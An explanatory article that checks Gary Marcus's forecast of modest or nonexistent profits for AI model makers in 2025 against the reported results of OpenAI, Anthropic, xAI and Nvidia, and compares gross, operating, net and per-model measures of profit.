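# Gary Marcus's 2025 prediction that AI model makers would see little profit

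## What did Gary Marcus predict about AI profits in 2025?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2014 he founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. In his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, he comments on new models, makes forecasts and reviews his earlier ones. Fortune (2025) traces his warnings about the limits of language models to 2019 and those about their economics to 2023.

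Marcus predicted that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitors would make little or no profit in 2025. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had never made a profit, but it had raised money at a valuation above $150 billion from investors who expected profits later.

### The forecast

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025), Marcus wrote that profits from AI models would "continue to be modest or nonexistent". This was third on his list, among his high-confidence predictions. He added in brackets that chip makers would continue to do well, because "shovels will continue to sell well throughout the gold rush". The shovels are chips, above all Nvidia's, and the prospectors are model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own general-purpose models and sell access to them. Chip makers can profit even if model makers don't, because much of what model makers spend on computing becomes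 revenue for chip makers.

Marcus published the post on or about 1 January 2025. In it, he called 2025 "this year", wished his readers a happy new year and mentioned "yesterday's bet" with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024), which sets out the bet, is dated 30 December 2024.

Marcus had high confidence in 17 of his 25 predictions, medium confidence in 6 and low confidence in 2. He attached no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether "high" meant 80% or 99%. He also gave no figure for profit. On 13 December 2024, a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered numerical answers to a survey about 2025 that covered AI revenue among other topics. Marcus pointed his own readers to a set of forecasting questions that included revenue.

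In nine of the 17 high-confidence items, including the one on profits, Marcus predicted that something would "continue". He was forecasting that the low profits he already saw in 2024 would last another year.

He had made nearly the same forecast a year earlier. On 10 March 2024 he posted seven predictions on Twitter: seven to ten models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, no massive advance beyond it, price wars, very little moat for anyone, no robust solution to hallucinations (the false statements that language models produce with confidence), modest lasting corporate adoption, and "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways". He opened the new post by reviewing that list and judged all seven about right, with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had announced in December but not released. Marcus wrote that total profits across all companies, excluding hardware makers, had been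 "modest at best", and that "Most companies involved have thus far lost money." At least three companies had gone through something close to an acquisition, with little profit for their investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round, and he conceded that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

The wording changed slightly between 2024 and 2025, which made the prediction easier to satisfy. The 2024 version, "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways", implies that there are some profits to split, so it would fit poorly if the industry lost money across the board. The 2025 version, "Modest or nonexistent", covers that case too and drops the number of companies. Marcus treated the two as one claim. In a later post, *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason* (2025), he returned to the March 2024 list and described similar models, no moat,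 a price war and modest profits as exactly where the industry stood.

### The argument behind it

Marcus initially based his economic case on weak demand rather than competition. In August 2023, in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, he argued that companies were valued as if their markets would be worth a trillion dollars, while revenue from generative AI was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He expected programmers to keep paying for the tools because they liked them, but thought other customers might give up on them after running into hallucinations. He did not think coding and marketing copy could support the valuations. He allowed that revenue might grow a thousandfold but thought it "mighty speculative" to assume so.

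Marcus's argument from weak demand would fail if customers turned up. Over the following year, he developed a second argument that could hold even if revenue grew quickly, and his 2025 forecast is based mostly on that one.

Marcus's prediction began with a claim about scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling had been the main way developers improved language models, and Marcus expected it to run into diminishing returns. The leader would then slow down, the followers would catch up, and several companies would end up with much the same product. *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, a post from February 2025, calls this "crowding at the top". His evidence comes from *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024), which plots scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Scores jumped hugely from GPT-2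 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, then rose little over the thirteen months to GPT-4 Turbo. He also counted five to seven recent models on a par with GPT-4 and none decisively ahead. The plot is tentative evidence, as he said himself, partly because scores on a test that stops at 100% have to flatten somewhere.

Because the models are similar, nobody has much of a technical moat, a lasting advantage that stops rivals from copying a product and forcing its price down. A reader who asked what the term meant was told, in the comments under the predictions, that it refers to a company being able to build something nobody else can for the next two or three years. Marcus had looked for such an advantage at OpenAI in November 2023, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and found none. Elon Musk's Grok had replicated much of OpenAI's work in a few months, and a new company under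 the investor Kai-Fu Lee had done something similar in less than a year.

Companies without a moat compete on price. *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, from the same month as the seven predictions, predicts price wars because "many other players appear to be catching up". Fortune (2024) reported in October that model makers had to compete on price because their models had become less distinct, and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 76% less per unit of output than at its launch in February.

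Meanwhile, the costs stay high. Marcus gave the fullest version of this argument in January 2024, as the third of ten problems listed in *OpenAI's Got 9.9 Problems, and Twitch Ain't One*. He cited estimates that training GPT-4 (the computing that creates the model) had cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the next model was rumoured to cost around a billion. The general principles for building these models were by then fairly well known in the industry, Google was catching up, and Meta was giving its models away. Language models might therefore quickly become commodities, price wars would follow, and profits "may continue to be elusive, or modest at best". Payments to copyright holders, the second problem on the list, would reduce any profits further. He repeated the argument with less hedging in *CONFIRMED* in November 2024, and was still referring readers to the January 2024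 version in *OpenAI is pondering "drastic" price cuts* in June 2026.

The weakest step is probably the one from falling prices to thin profits. The same Fortune article gave a second reason for the price cuts: engineers had found cheaper ways to run large models. If a company's price and cost per answer both fall by three quarters, its percentage margin on each answer stays the same, and it earns more than before if customers then ask for ten times as many answers. Judging the effect on profits therefore requires knowing how costs changed as well as prices.

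Oddly, Marcus also gave his profit forecast high confidence but gave only medium confidence to another prediction on the 2025 list, "Technical moat will continue to be elusive," even though his argument for low profits rests partly on the missing moat. The two ratings are consistent because profits could stay low for another reason. A model maker that spends more than it earns on training the next model will report a loss even if no rival undercuts it. Marcus also had a simpler reason for confidence, since by his own account OpenAI did not expect a profit before 2029. So losses in 2025 could make the forecast true without showing that his explanation was right.

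### Five ways to state one company's result

"Profit" can mean several things, and a fast-growing company can do well on one measure and very badly on another. For example, suppose an invented model maker called Quillet has monthly revenue (what it earns from customers, before any costs) that rises in equal steps from $5 million in January 2025 to $15 million in December, for a total of $120 million that year.

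In January 2026 Quillet announces annualised revenue of $180 million. This figure, also called the run rate, is one recent month's revenue, $15 million, multiplied by twelve. The calculation is correct, but Quillet's actual revenue in 2025 was $120 million. The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes.

Quillet spent $70 million on serving customers, mostly for inference, the computing that runs a finished model for its users. It spent another $110 million on research and training, and $40 million on marketing and administration, half of it pay in shares. Quillet had also borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. These notes rose in value by $40 million during the year. Quillet recorded the increase as a loss, but it was a non-cash charge, meaning that no money left the company.

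| Measure | Calculation | Quillet in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | Revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers: 120 − 70 | $50 million profit |
| Operating result | Gross profit minus research, training, marketing and administration: 50 − 110 − 40 | $100 million loss |
| Adjusted operating result | Operating result without the pay in shares: −100 + 20 | $80 million loss |
| Net result | Operating result after interest, tax and changes in the value of financing: −100 − 40 | $140 million loss |

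Quillet makes money on its customers but lost more than it took in, so its chief executive and a critic can describe its finances differently and both be telling the truth.

### What the wording leaves open

Marcus did not say whose profits count, but he clearly meant to exclude chip makers, since he put them in a separate bracket and forecast the opposite for them. In March 2025 he called Nvidia the largest company "actually making serious profits from AI", and in his December 2025 review he again set it apart from the other AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, nonetheless counted Nvidia's earnings against the March 2024 version. It is less clear whether the forecast covers Google, which trains its own models inside a very profitable advertising business, Microsoft, which rents computing to model makers, or the many smaller companies that build products on models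 somebody else trained. It is also unclear whether one profitable model maker would prove the forecast wrong or whether the industry's combined result decides. The phrase "total profits across all companies" in the review of 2024 favours the combined result.

He also didn't name a measure of profit, but operating profit fits his reasoning best. He gave the cost of training as a main reason why profits would be elusive, and gross profit excludes that cost, so he can hardly have meant gross profit. When he wrote that companies had "lost money" and that OpenAI had a "burn rate in the billions", he was talking about what remains after all the spending. Net profit would fit too, except that a large non-cash charge can increase a net loss for reasons unrelated to selling AI models.

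Marcus also did not say how large a profit could be and still count as "modest." Against OpenAI's valuation of over $150 billion, a profit of $1 billion a year would be modest, because a buyer at that price would need more than 150 years to earn the money back. The same profit might look respectable as a share of revenue, and it would be a major achievement for a company that had never made a profit. Marcus had argued since 2023 that the business did not justify the valuations, so valuation is the natural measure for him to use. It is also the measure that makes his prediction easiest to meet, because the higher investors push a company's price, the larger a profit can be and still count as modest.

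Even so, some results would have clearly proved the forecast wrong. If OpenAI, Anthropic and the other model makers had together made an operating profit of, say, $10 billion in 2025 after paying for training, that would not have been "modest or nonexistent" under any definition. An operating profit of several billion dollars at one leading model maker would have nearly settled the matter, though a defender could still have pointed to losses elsewhere. Soaring revenue, a healthy gross profit or a record valuation would not have been enough. (Marcus separately suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations might start to fall in 2025.) The bracketed remark about shovels could have proved wrong on its own if chip makers' sales or earnings had slumped. Marcus had raised a similar possibility in *CONFIRMED*, about seven weeks before the forecast, when he warned that Nvidia "might take a hit"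 once the bubble burst, but he expected the boom to continue in 2025.

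## Did the companies that build AI models make a profit in 2025?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, all lost money in 2025. Together they had operating losses of about $35 billion on revenue of about $21 billion. The figures for xAI are those of the SpaceX division it now belongs to. These losses mean the main part of Marcus's forecast was correct.

All three were private companies during 2025, so outsiders had to rely on leaks and on figures the companies chose to announce. Better evidence became available in 2026. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February, and Anthropic filed prospectuses, the documents a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI did not file one, but somebody leaked its audited accounts in June.

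### OpenAI

The independent journalist Ed Zitron published the main figures from OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He had viewed the audited documents, and he wrote that the Financial Times had independently verified them. OpenAI did not release them itself. In *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) was reluctant to judge leaked numbers, but thought they only confirmed what people already knew about the company's spending. Small errors in the leak wouldn't matter for Marcus's forecast, because the accounts would have to be wrong by more than $20 billion for OpenAI to have broken even.

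OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, about three and a half times the $3.7 billion of 2024. It spent $34 billion: $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the direct cost of its services, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion on administration. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, up from $8.78 billion in 2024. OpenAI lost less per dollar of revenue than the year before ($1.60 rather than $2.37), but revenue grew so much that the total loss more than doubled.

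OpenAI spent about $6 billion more on research and development than it earned in revenue, so it would have lost money even if it had spent nothing on serving customers, marketing or administration.

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, which was about half of its spending and some $4 billion more than its entire revenue. Of the payments to Microsoft, $10.59 billion counted as research and development, which Zitron took to be mostly the cost of training models, and $6.05 billion counted as the cost of serving customers. OpenAI received much less from two of its investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million).

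OpenAI could carry on because investors kept funding it. It ended the year with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half in cash. According to TechSpot, it has told investors that it hopes to be profitable by 2030.

The headlines mostly gave a different number, a loss of $38.5 billion. OpenAI's accounts get there from the operating loss as follows:

- The operating loss was $20.92 billion.
- A non-cash charge added $41.55 billion.
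- Interest and other smaller items reduced the loss by about $2.1 billion, for a total net loss of $60.35 billion.
- The accounts assigned $21.82 billion of that loss to other holders, in two parts of $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion.
- The remaining $38.53 billion was the net loss attributable to OpenAI.

The charge came from what the accounts call convertible interests and a warrant liability. Convertible interests can turn into shares, like Quillet's notes, and a warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price. In both cases the company owes somebody shares, so it records a loss when the shares rise in value. The loss is real, since the existing owners will own a smaller part of the company when the investor receives the shares. But it comes from investors valuing the company more highly and has nothing to do with whether selling AI models is profitable. Zitron connected OpenAI's charge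 to its conversion from a non-profit to a for-profit company that year.

A deduction for other holders usually shows how much of a loss falls on outsiders who own part of a business. The parent company first reports the whole loss of any business it controls, then deducts the outsiders' share. That would fit OpenAI, where a non-profit controlled a business that investors partly owned. On this reading, the deduction doesn't remove any costs, and $60.35 billion is the net loss of the whole enterprise. Zitron found the deduction unclear and described it as removing costs.

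The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline is a poor measure of how the business changed, because he compared the attributable net loss in 2025 with the $5.09 billion loss in 2024, which included no charge close to the size of the one in 2025. The operating loss grew about 2.4 times.

TechSpot, by contrast, called the $38.5 billion loss somewhat misleading and put the loss without the accounting adjustment at "closer to $8 billion", which it thought better reflected the underlying business. It gave no calculation, and the published figures don't produce that number. Subtracting the $41.55 billion charge from the total net loss leaves a loss of $18.8 billion. Subtracting it from the attributable loss gives a $3 billion profit, which is meaningless because some of the charge presumably fell on the other holders too. Getting from the operating loss to $8 billion requires leaving out about $13 billion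 of ordinary costs, or counting only some owners' share of them.

The operating loss, which also fits Marcus's reasoning best, is a better guide than either press figure. It doesn't depend on how OpenAI divides its losses among its owners, and it is a line in the audited accounts, so nobody has to guess what went into it. (A loss of $8 billion would have satisfied Marcus's forecast anyway.)

### Anthropic

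Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters reviewed it and reported its contents in late September. The public version followed on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the first detailed look at the company's finances.

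Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. Its revenue was $4.59 billion, up from $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023. These figures are from *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026), which took them from coverage of the public filing. They match the figures in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), an account of the draft from a month earlier.

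According to reports on the draft, Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of that, about three times as much as in 2024, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, added that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of the year's revenue.

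Anthropic grew quickly during 2025, but its loss in dollars grew too. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives revenue of $1.16 billion, computing costs of $2.33 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion for the first half of the year. Subtracting these from the full-year figures leaves revenue of about $3.4 billion, computing costs of about $5 billion and an operating loss of about $5.9 billion for the second half. Revenue roughly tripled from one half to the next, and the operating loss nearly tripled.

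The net loss was far bigger, at $41.97 billion according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The cause was the same as at OpenAI. Dina reported that about $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for the rise in value of financing that could later convert into Anthropic shares. The two stages of disclosure agree here too, since the net loss in the public filing exceeds the operating loss by $33.9 billion.

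Anthropic amended the prospectus in November as it settled the terms of the sale. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, includes the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. But US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, and investors can sue over false statements in it, so it is better evidence than a leak or a company announcement.

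### xAI and the smaller developers

xAI is harder to assess because it no longer reports as a separate company. SpaceX divides its results into rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service and AI. Space Daily's *Most people think of SpaceX as a rocket company* (2026) gives the 2025 figures from the prospectus that SpaceX amended in June: the AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.36 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* called the prospectus the first audited public look at how Starlink and the xAI merger had reshaped the company.

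The AI division also includes X, the social network formerly called Twitter. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *spacex s1 analysis*, listed the division's business as advertising on X, subscriptions and xAI's computing infrastructure. So the division's $3.2 billion in revenue overstates what Musk's company earned from AI models, perhaps by a lot. xAI's own loss may also be larger or smaller than the division's, depending on how X did. But it is very hard to believe that xAI broke even, because X would then have had to lose more than $6 billion, about twice the whole division's revenue.

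SpaceX published no net result for the division. The company as a whole had a net loss of $4.9 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Its operating loss was smaller, at $2.59 billion, because Starlink's operating profit of $4.42 billion paid for much of the AI spending.

The AI division's operating loss probably also understates how much cash it spent. Tunguz put its capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, at $12.7 billion for the year. Accountants spread that cost over the years the equipment is in use, so most of it will reduce later results. Anthropic mainly rented computing from cloud providers in 2025, and rent reduces profit immediately. The two operating losses are therefore not quite comparable, and xAI's looks smaller than it would if it had rented everything.

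Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses covered only part of 2025, during which each company lost roughly ten times its revenue. Both were much smaller than OpenAI, with revenue well under $100 million.

The most likely exceptions are small companies with a narrow product and modest training costs. David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, told The Register in 2022 that the company was already profitable. Midjourney publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't check whether that was still true in 2025 or how large the profit was. Even a profit of $350 million, which would be very good for a company of that kind, would offset only 1% of the three large developers' operating losses.

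### Why the companies looked bigger than they were

In 2025 and early 2026, the business press mostly reported annualised revenue. At the end of 2025, this was about $21.4 billion for OpenAI and about $9 billion for Anthropic. Their actual revenue for the year was $13.07 billion and $4.59 billion, so the annualised figure was 64% higher for OpenAI and nearly twice as high for Anthropic.

OpenAI's run rate works out to about $1.8 billion a month, which is consistent with TechSpot's statement that its monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's run rate works out to $750 million a month, compared with average monthly revenue of about $190 million in the first half of 2025 and about $570 million in the second.

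Comparing a year-end run rate with a full year's costs can make a company's losses look much smaller than they were. Anthropic's 2025 operating loss was $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, but dividing that loss by its year-end run rate gives 90 cents. For OpenAI, the loss was $1.60 per dollar of revenue, and the same error reduces it to 98 cents.

Comparing one company's annual results with another's run rate can also mislead. In June 2026 Garfinkle contrasted OpenAI's results for 2025 with Anthropic's run rate of around $47 billion, noting that Anthropic's losses were still unknown. Anthropic had about a third of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but a reader could easily conclude from this comparison that it was more than three times OpenAI's size, because the run rate reflected growth after the year had ended. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also warned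 that Anthropic's run rates are not directly comparable with the revenue that most public software companies report. Part of the reason is the way Anthropic counts sales made through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A run rate doesn't include costs. Anthropic's run rate rose steeply through the second half of 2025, when its operating loss was growing fastest.

### The chip makers

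Marcus's remark that chip makers would continue to do well also came true. Nvidia made a net profit of about $77 billion in the nine months to late October 2025, according to its quarterly reports. That was more than the roughly $73 billion it made in the whole of its previous fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, and more than twice the combined operating losses of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division.

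The model makers often paid Nvidia indirectly, by renting its chips from cloud providers that had bought them. Some of their money went elsewhere, since Anthropic also trains its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Nvidia also sells to large technology companies with profitable businesses of their own, so it did not depend on the loss-making developers alone.

The table gives the 2025 results of the three large developers.

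| Company | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion loss | $60.35 billion loss, of which $38.53 billion attributable to OpenAI | Audited accounts, leaked in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion loss | $41.97 billion loss | Prospectus, public since October 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX's AI division, including X) | $3.20 billion | $6.36 billion loss | Not reported separately | SpaceX's prospectus, amended in June 2026 |

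## Does the answer change with the definition of profit?

The forecast was right if Marcus meant operating profit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lost money in 2025 after all their running costs. It would be wrong if he meant gross profit, or if he included the profits of chip makers such as Nvidia. Marcus's reasoning about training costs rules out gross profit, and his wording rules out the chip makers. Profit per model is a harder case, and AI executives used it in 2025 to explain their losses.

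Adjusted operating profit, which usually leaves out pay in shares, gives the same answer as operating profit. OpenAI awarded its staff about $6 billion in shares in 2025, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Without that cost, OpenAI would still have lost about $15 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin was negative in every quarter of 2025, according to Nolan's report on its prospectus.

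### Gross profit

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and direct service costs of $7.5 billion, which left a gross profit of $5.57 billion, or 43% of revenue. The same calculation for 2024 gives $1.05 billion, or 28%.

The article *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* cited these margins against Zitron, who had published the accounts. Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on their paying customers. If that were true, growth would increase their losses. But a company that makes money on each customer can in principle grow until it covers its fixed costs, the largest of which is developing new models.

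But this cost has not stayed fixed. OpenAI's gross profit rose by about $4.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, while its research and development spending rose by $11.4 billion. That spending fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue, but it would have had to fall below 43 cents for gross profit to cover it.

The 43% also depends on where OpenAI records the cost of free users, who make up about 95% of ChatGPT's users. A company can count that cost as part of serving customers, which lowers gross profit, or as marketing. The Information reported in April 2026 that some start-ups choose marketing, which raises their gross margins but doesn't change their overall losses.

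It is unclear whether OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue. The Information reported that it does so by default, while Anthropic lists this cost as a separate operating expense. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also counts the cost against OpenAI's gross margin. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI instead counted it as marketing in the first half of 2025, because its reported marketing spending had jumped so much.

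Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, put OpenAI's 2025 inference bill at $8.4 billion, with $4.5 billion for paying users and $3.9 billion for everyone else. That is more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the audited accounts, so if both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference elsewhere. This may partly explain why Muppidi reported a gross margin of only 33%.

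If the $7.5 billion includes none of the spending on free users, adding that spending would reduce OpenAI's gross profit to $1.7 billion, or 13% of revenue. If the $7.5 billion includes all of it, OpenAI could report a gross profit of $9.5 billion, or 72% of revenue, just by counting that spending as marketing. The operating loss would be $20.92 billion either way, which is a good reason to prefer it to gross profit as a measure.

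Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% for 2025, up from minus 94% the year before. On revenue of $4.59 billion, that is a gross profit of about $1.8 billion. This brings the two companies' combined gross profit to about $7.4 billion, based on audited and expected figures. That clearly isn't "nonexistent", and it looks "modest" only compared with the companies' valuations. If profit means gross profit, the forecast was probably wrong.

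### Profit before training

Sam Altman claimed more than a positive gross margin in August 2025, when he told reporters over dinner in San Francisco that OpenAI was profitable on inference. He added, "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company."

The accounts support the claim about inference but not the one about the company. In 2025, OpenAI's costs for services, marketing and administration exceeded its revenue by $1.73 billion, before any spending on research and development, so it would have lost money even without training. Altman may have been thinking of a better month, or of a measure that leaves out pay in shares, but it is hard to justify "very profitable" with these numbers.

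Muppidi reported a figure closer to what Altman described. If only the cost of running models for paying users is subtracted, OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue in October 2025, up from about 52% at the end of 2024. That measure leaves out the cost of serving free users, though many paying customers presumably started as free ones.

Commenting on confidential accounts published by the Wall Street Journal, Zaruko (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both show investors their profitability with and without training costs. The figure without training costs can help an investor judge whether customers are worth having, but it can show that the company makes a profit only if the company could stop training new models and keep its customers.

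### Profit per model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a better answer to the problem of training costs. He gave it in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, and *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes the main passage. Amodei treated each model as a separate company. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. Its successor costs $1 billion to train and brings in $2 billion a year later.

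| Year | Revenue from the model trained the year before | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | $100 million loss |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |

The company's losses grow eightfold and then tenfold, although each model released so far has earned twice what it cost. The company loses money because it is paying for a much larger model that hasn't earned anything yet. If it keeps its training budget at $10 billion in 2026 and the 2025 model brings in $20 billion, it makes $10 billion that year.

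Amodei's arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out the cost of running the models, which he acknowledged. At a gross margin of 40%, the model that cost $1 billion to train and brought in $2 billion would have $800 million left after running costs, so it would lose $200 million. It would need revenue of two and a half times its training cost to break even.

A model also has to earn its money quickly, because customers move to a better one when it appears. Sevilla and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they estimated the revenue and costs of everything it sold during those four months:

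- Revenue was about $6 billion.
- Inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. They put the margin at roughly 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%.
- Staff who worked on running the products cost about $1 billion, marketing $0.5 billion and administration $0.2 billion. OpenAI therefore about broke even before research, and probably made a loss once it had paid Microsoft its share of revenue.
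- Research and development in the four months before the launch cost about $5 billion.

So GPT-5 earned back about 40% of those development costs, even on the generous assumption that only inference counts against its revenue. At that rate it would have needed ten months to earn back all of them, but it had four months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

These estimates predate the leak of OpenAI's accounts. The audited gross margin of 43% would raise GPT-5's gross profit to about $2.6 billion. But OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than the $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues had assumed. Raising their $5 billion estimate for GPT-5's research and development in proportion gives $6.4 billion, and the gross profit would still cover about 40% of that.

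The weakest part of the analysis is the choice of which research to charge to GPT-5. Four months of spending leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on, and it includes work that will help later models. A different choice could move the cost by billions of dollars. Still, the gap is wide enough that OpenAI would have to assign more than half of those four months' research to other models before GPT-5 came out ahead. (Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which it disclosed.)

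On this evidence, Marcus's forecast holds for OpenAI when profit is counted per model. Anthropic came closer to what Amodei described. It spent roughly $2.4 billion on computing in 2024. If the reported gross margin is right, about $0.7 billion of that went on serving customers, and the other $1.7 billion or so is about equal to its gross profit in 2025. So the 2024 models may have earned back their computing costs, though not the salaries of the people who built them, and some of the 2025 gross profit came from newer models released that year.

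### What happened in 2026

Amodei's argument implies that a company's losses should shrink once revenue grows faster than training costs. That happened at Anthropic within months. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than its total spending in 2025. The figures Nolan reported from the prospectus show that whether it made a profit depended on the measure.

| Measure | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | What the measure does |
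|---|---|---|
| Net result | $80.7 billion loss | Includes a non-cash charge of $72.4 billion on notes that convert into shares |
| Operating result | $693 million loss | Counts all running costs, including training and pay in shares |
| Adjusted operating result | $1.6 billion profit | Leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity |
| Operating cash flow | $3.9 billion received | Counts money from running the business when it arrives or leaves |

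Depending on the definition of profit, a reader could see the same six months as one of the largest losses any company has ever recorded or as proof that AI models make money. The operating result is again the most useful measure, because it excludes the $72.4 billion charge but includes pay in shares, which is a real cost to the existing owners. By that measure, Anthropic lost about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.76 in 2025.

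Anthropic did better in the second quarter than in the half-year as a whole. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The $5 billion of short-term compute accounts for the swing. Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.29 billion, according to the unaudited results reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

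These results make Amodei's argument much more believable for Anthropic. Its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. Even if its gross margin had stayed at 40%, its gross profit would have been about $13 billion, enough to repay the roughly $10 billion it spent in 2025 on everything except serving customers. Some of the revenue came from models trained in 2026, so the comparison overstates what the older models earned, but the 2025 losses still look like an investment that paid off quickly.

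OpenAI's results went the other way at first. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) gave operating losses of $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3 billion for the second. Together these exceed its operating loss for all of 2025. Its research and development spending in the first quarter was $8.6 billion, almost four times its gross profit of $2.2 billion, compared with about three and a half times in 2025.

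Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, to $10 billion. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, but Anthropic had an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter.

The two companies' percentages aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through cloud partners as revenue and records the partners' share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales. Sacra's *OpenAI* points out that this difference doesn't by itself make either company more or less profitable. The difference therefore can't explain why one was near break-even and the other was losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

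The per-model argument can be right about some companies but not others, depending on whether a company's revenue grows quickly enough to pay for the last model before the next one replaces it. Nobody could have settled that from the 2025 results, and Marcus's forecast covered only that year.

### Whose profits count

Oliver Habryka thought Marcus had already been wrong about 2024. Marcus had claimed that all seven of his predictions for that year were correct and then asked Habryka for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite and judged which fitted the facts better. He gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7 overall and about 0.1 out of 1 for "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways".

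Habryka's main evidence was Nvidia, whose profit exceeded the combined operating costs of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought the model makers' low profits were misleading, because these companies were choosing to reinvest what they earned. He counted only about four companies with a large share of the profits, well under seven. He argued that an investor who had listened to Marcus would have missed enormous gains.

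Marcus replied that Habryka was "inventing your own definition" of profits. Another participant agreed, since Marcus had clearly not meant to include the companies that supply AI model makers.

Marcus had the better case in this exchange, although he invited the dispute by not saying in 2024 whose profits he meant. His 2025 prediction made that clear. He had predicted both Nvidia's profits and the model makers' losses, which together come to a large positive total for 2025. Habryka's point about reinvestment is stronger than the objection based on Nvidia's profits because it doesn't depend on Nvidia. It is essentially Amodei's argument, and in 2025 it fitted Anthropic better than OpenAI.

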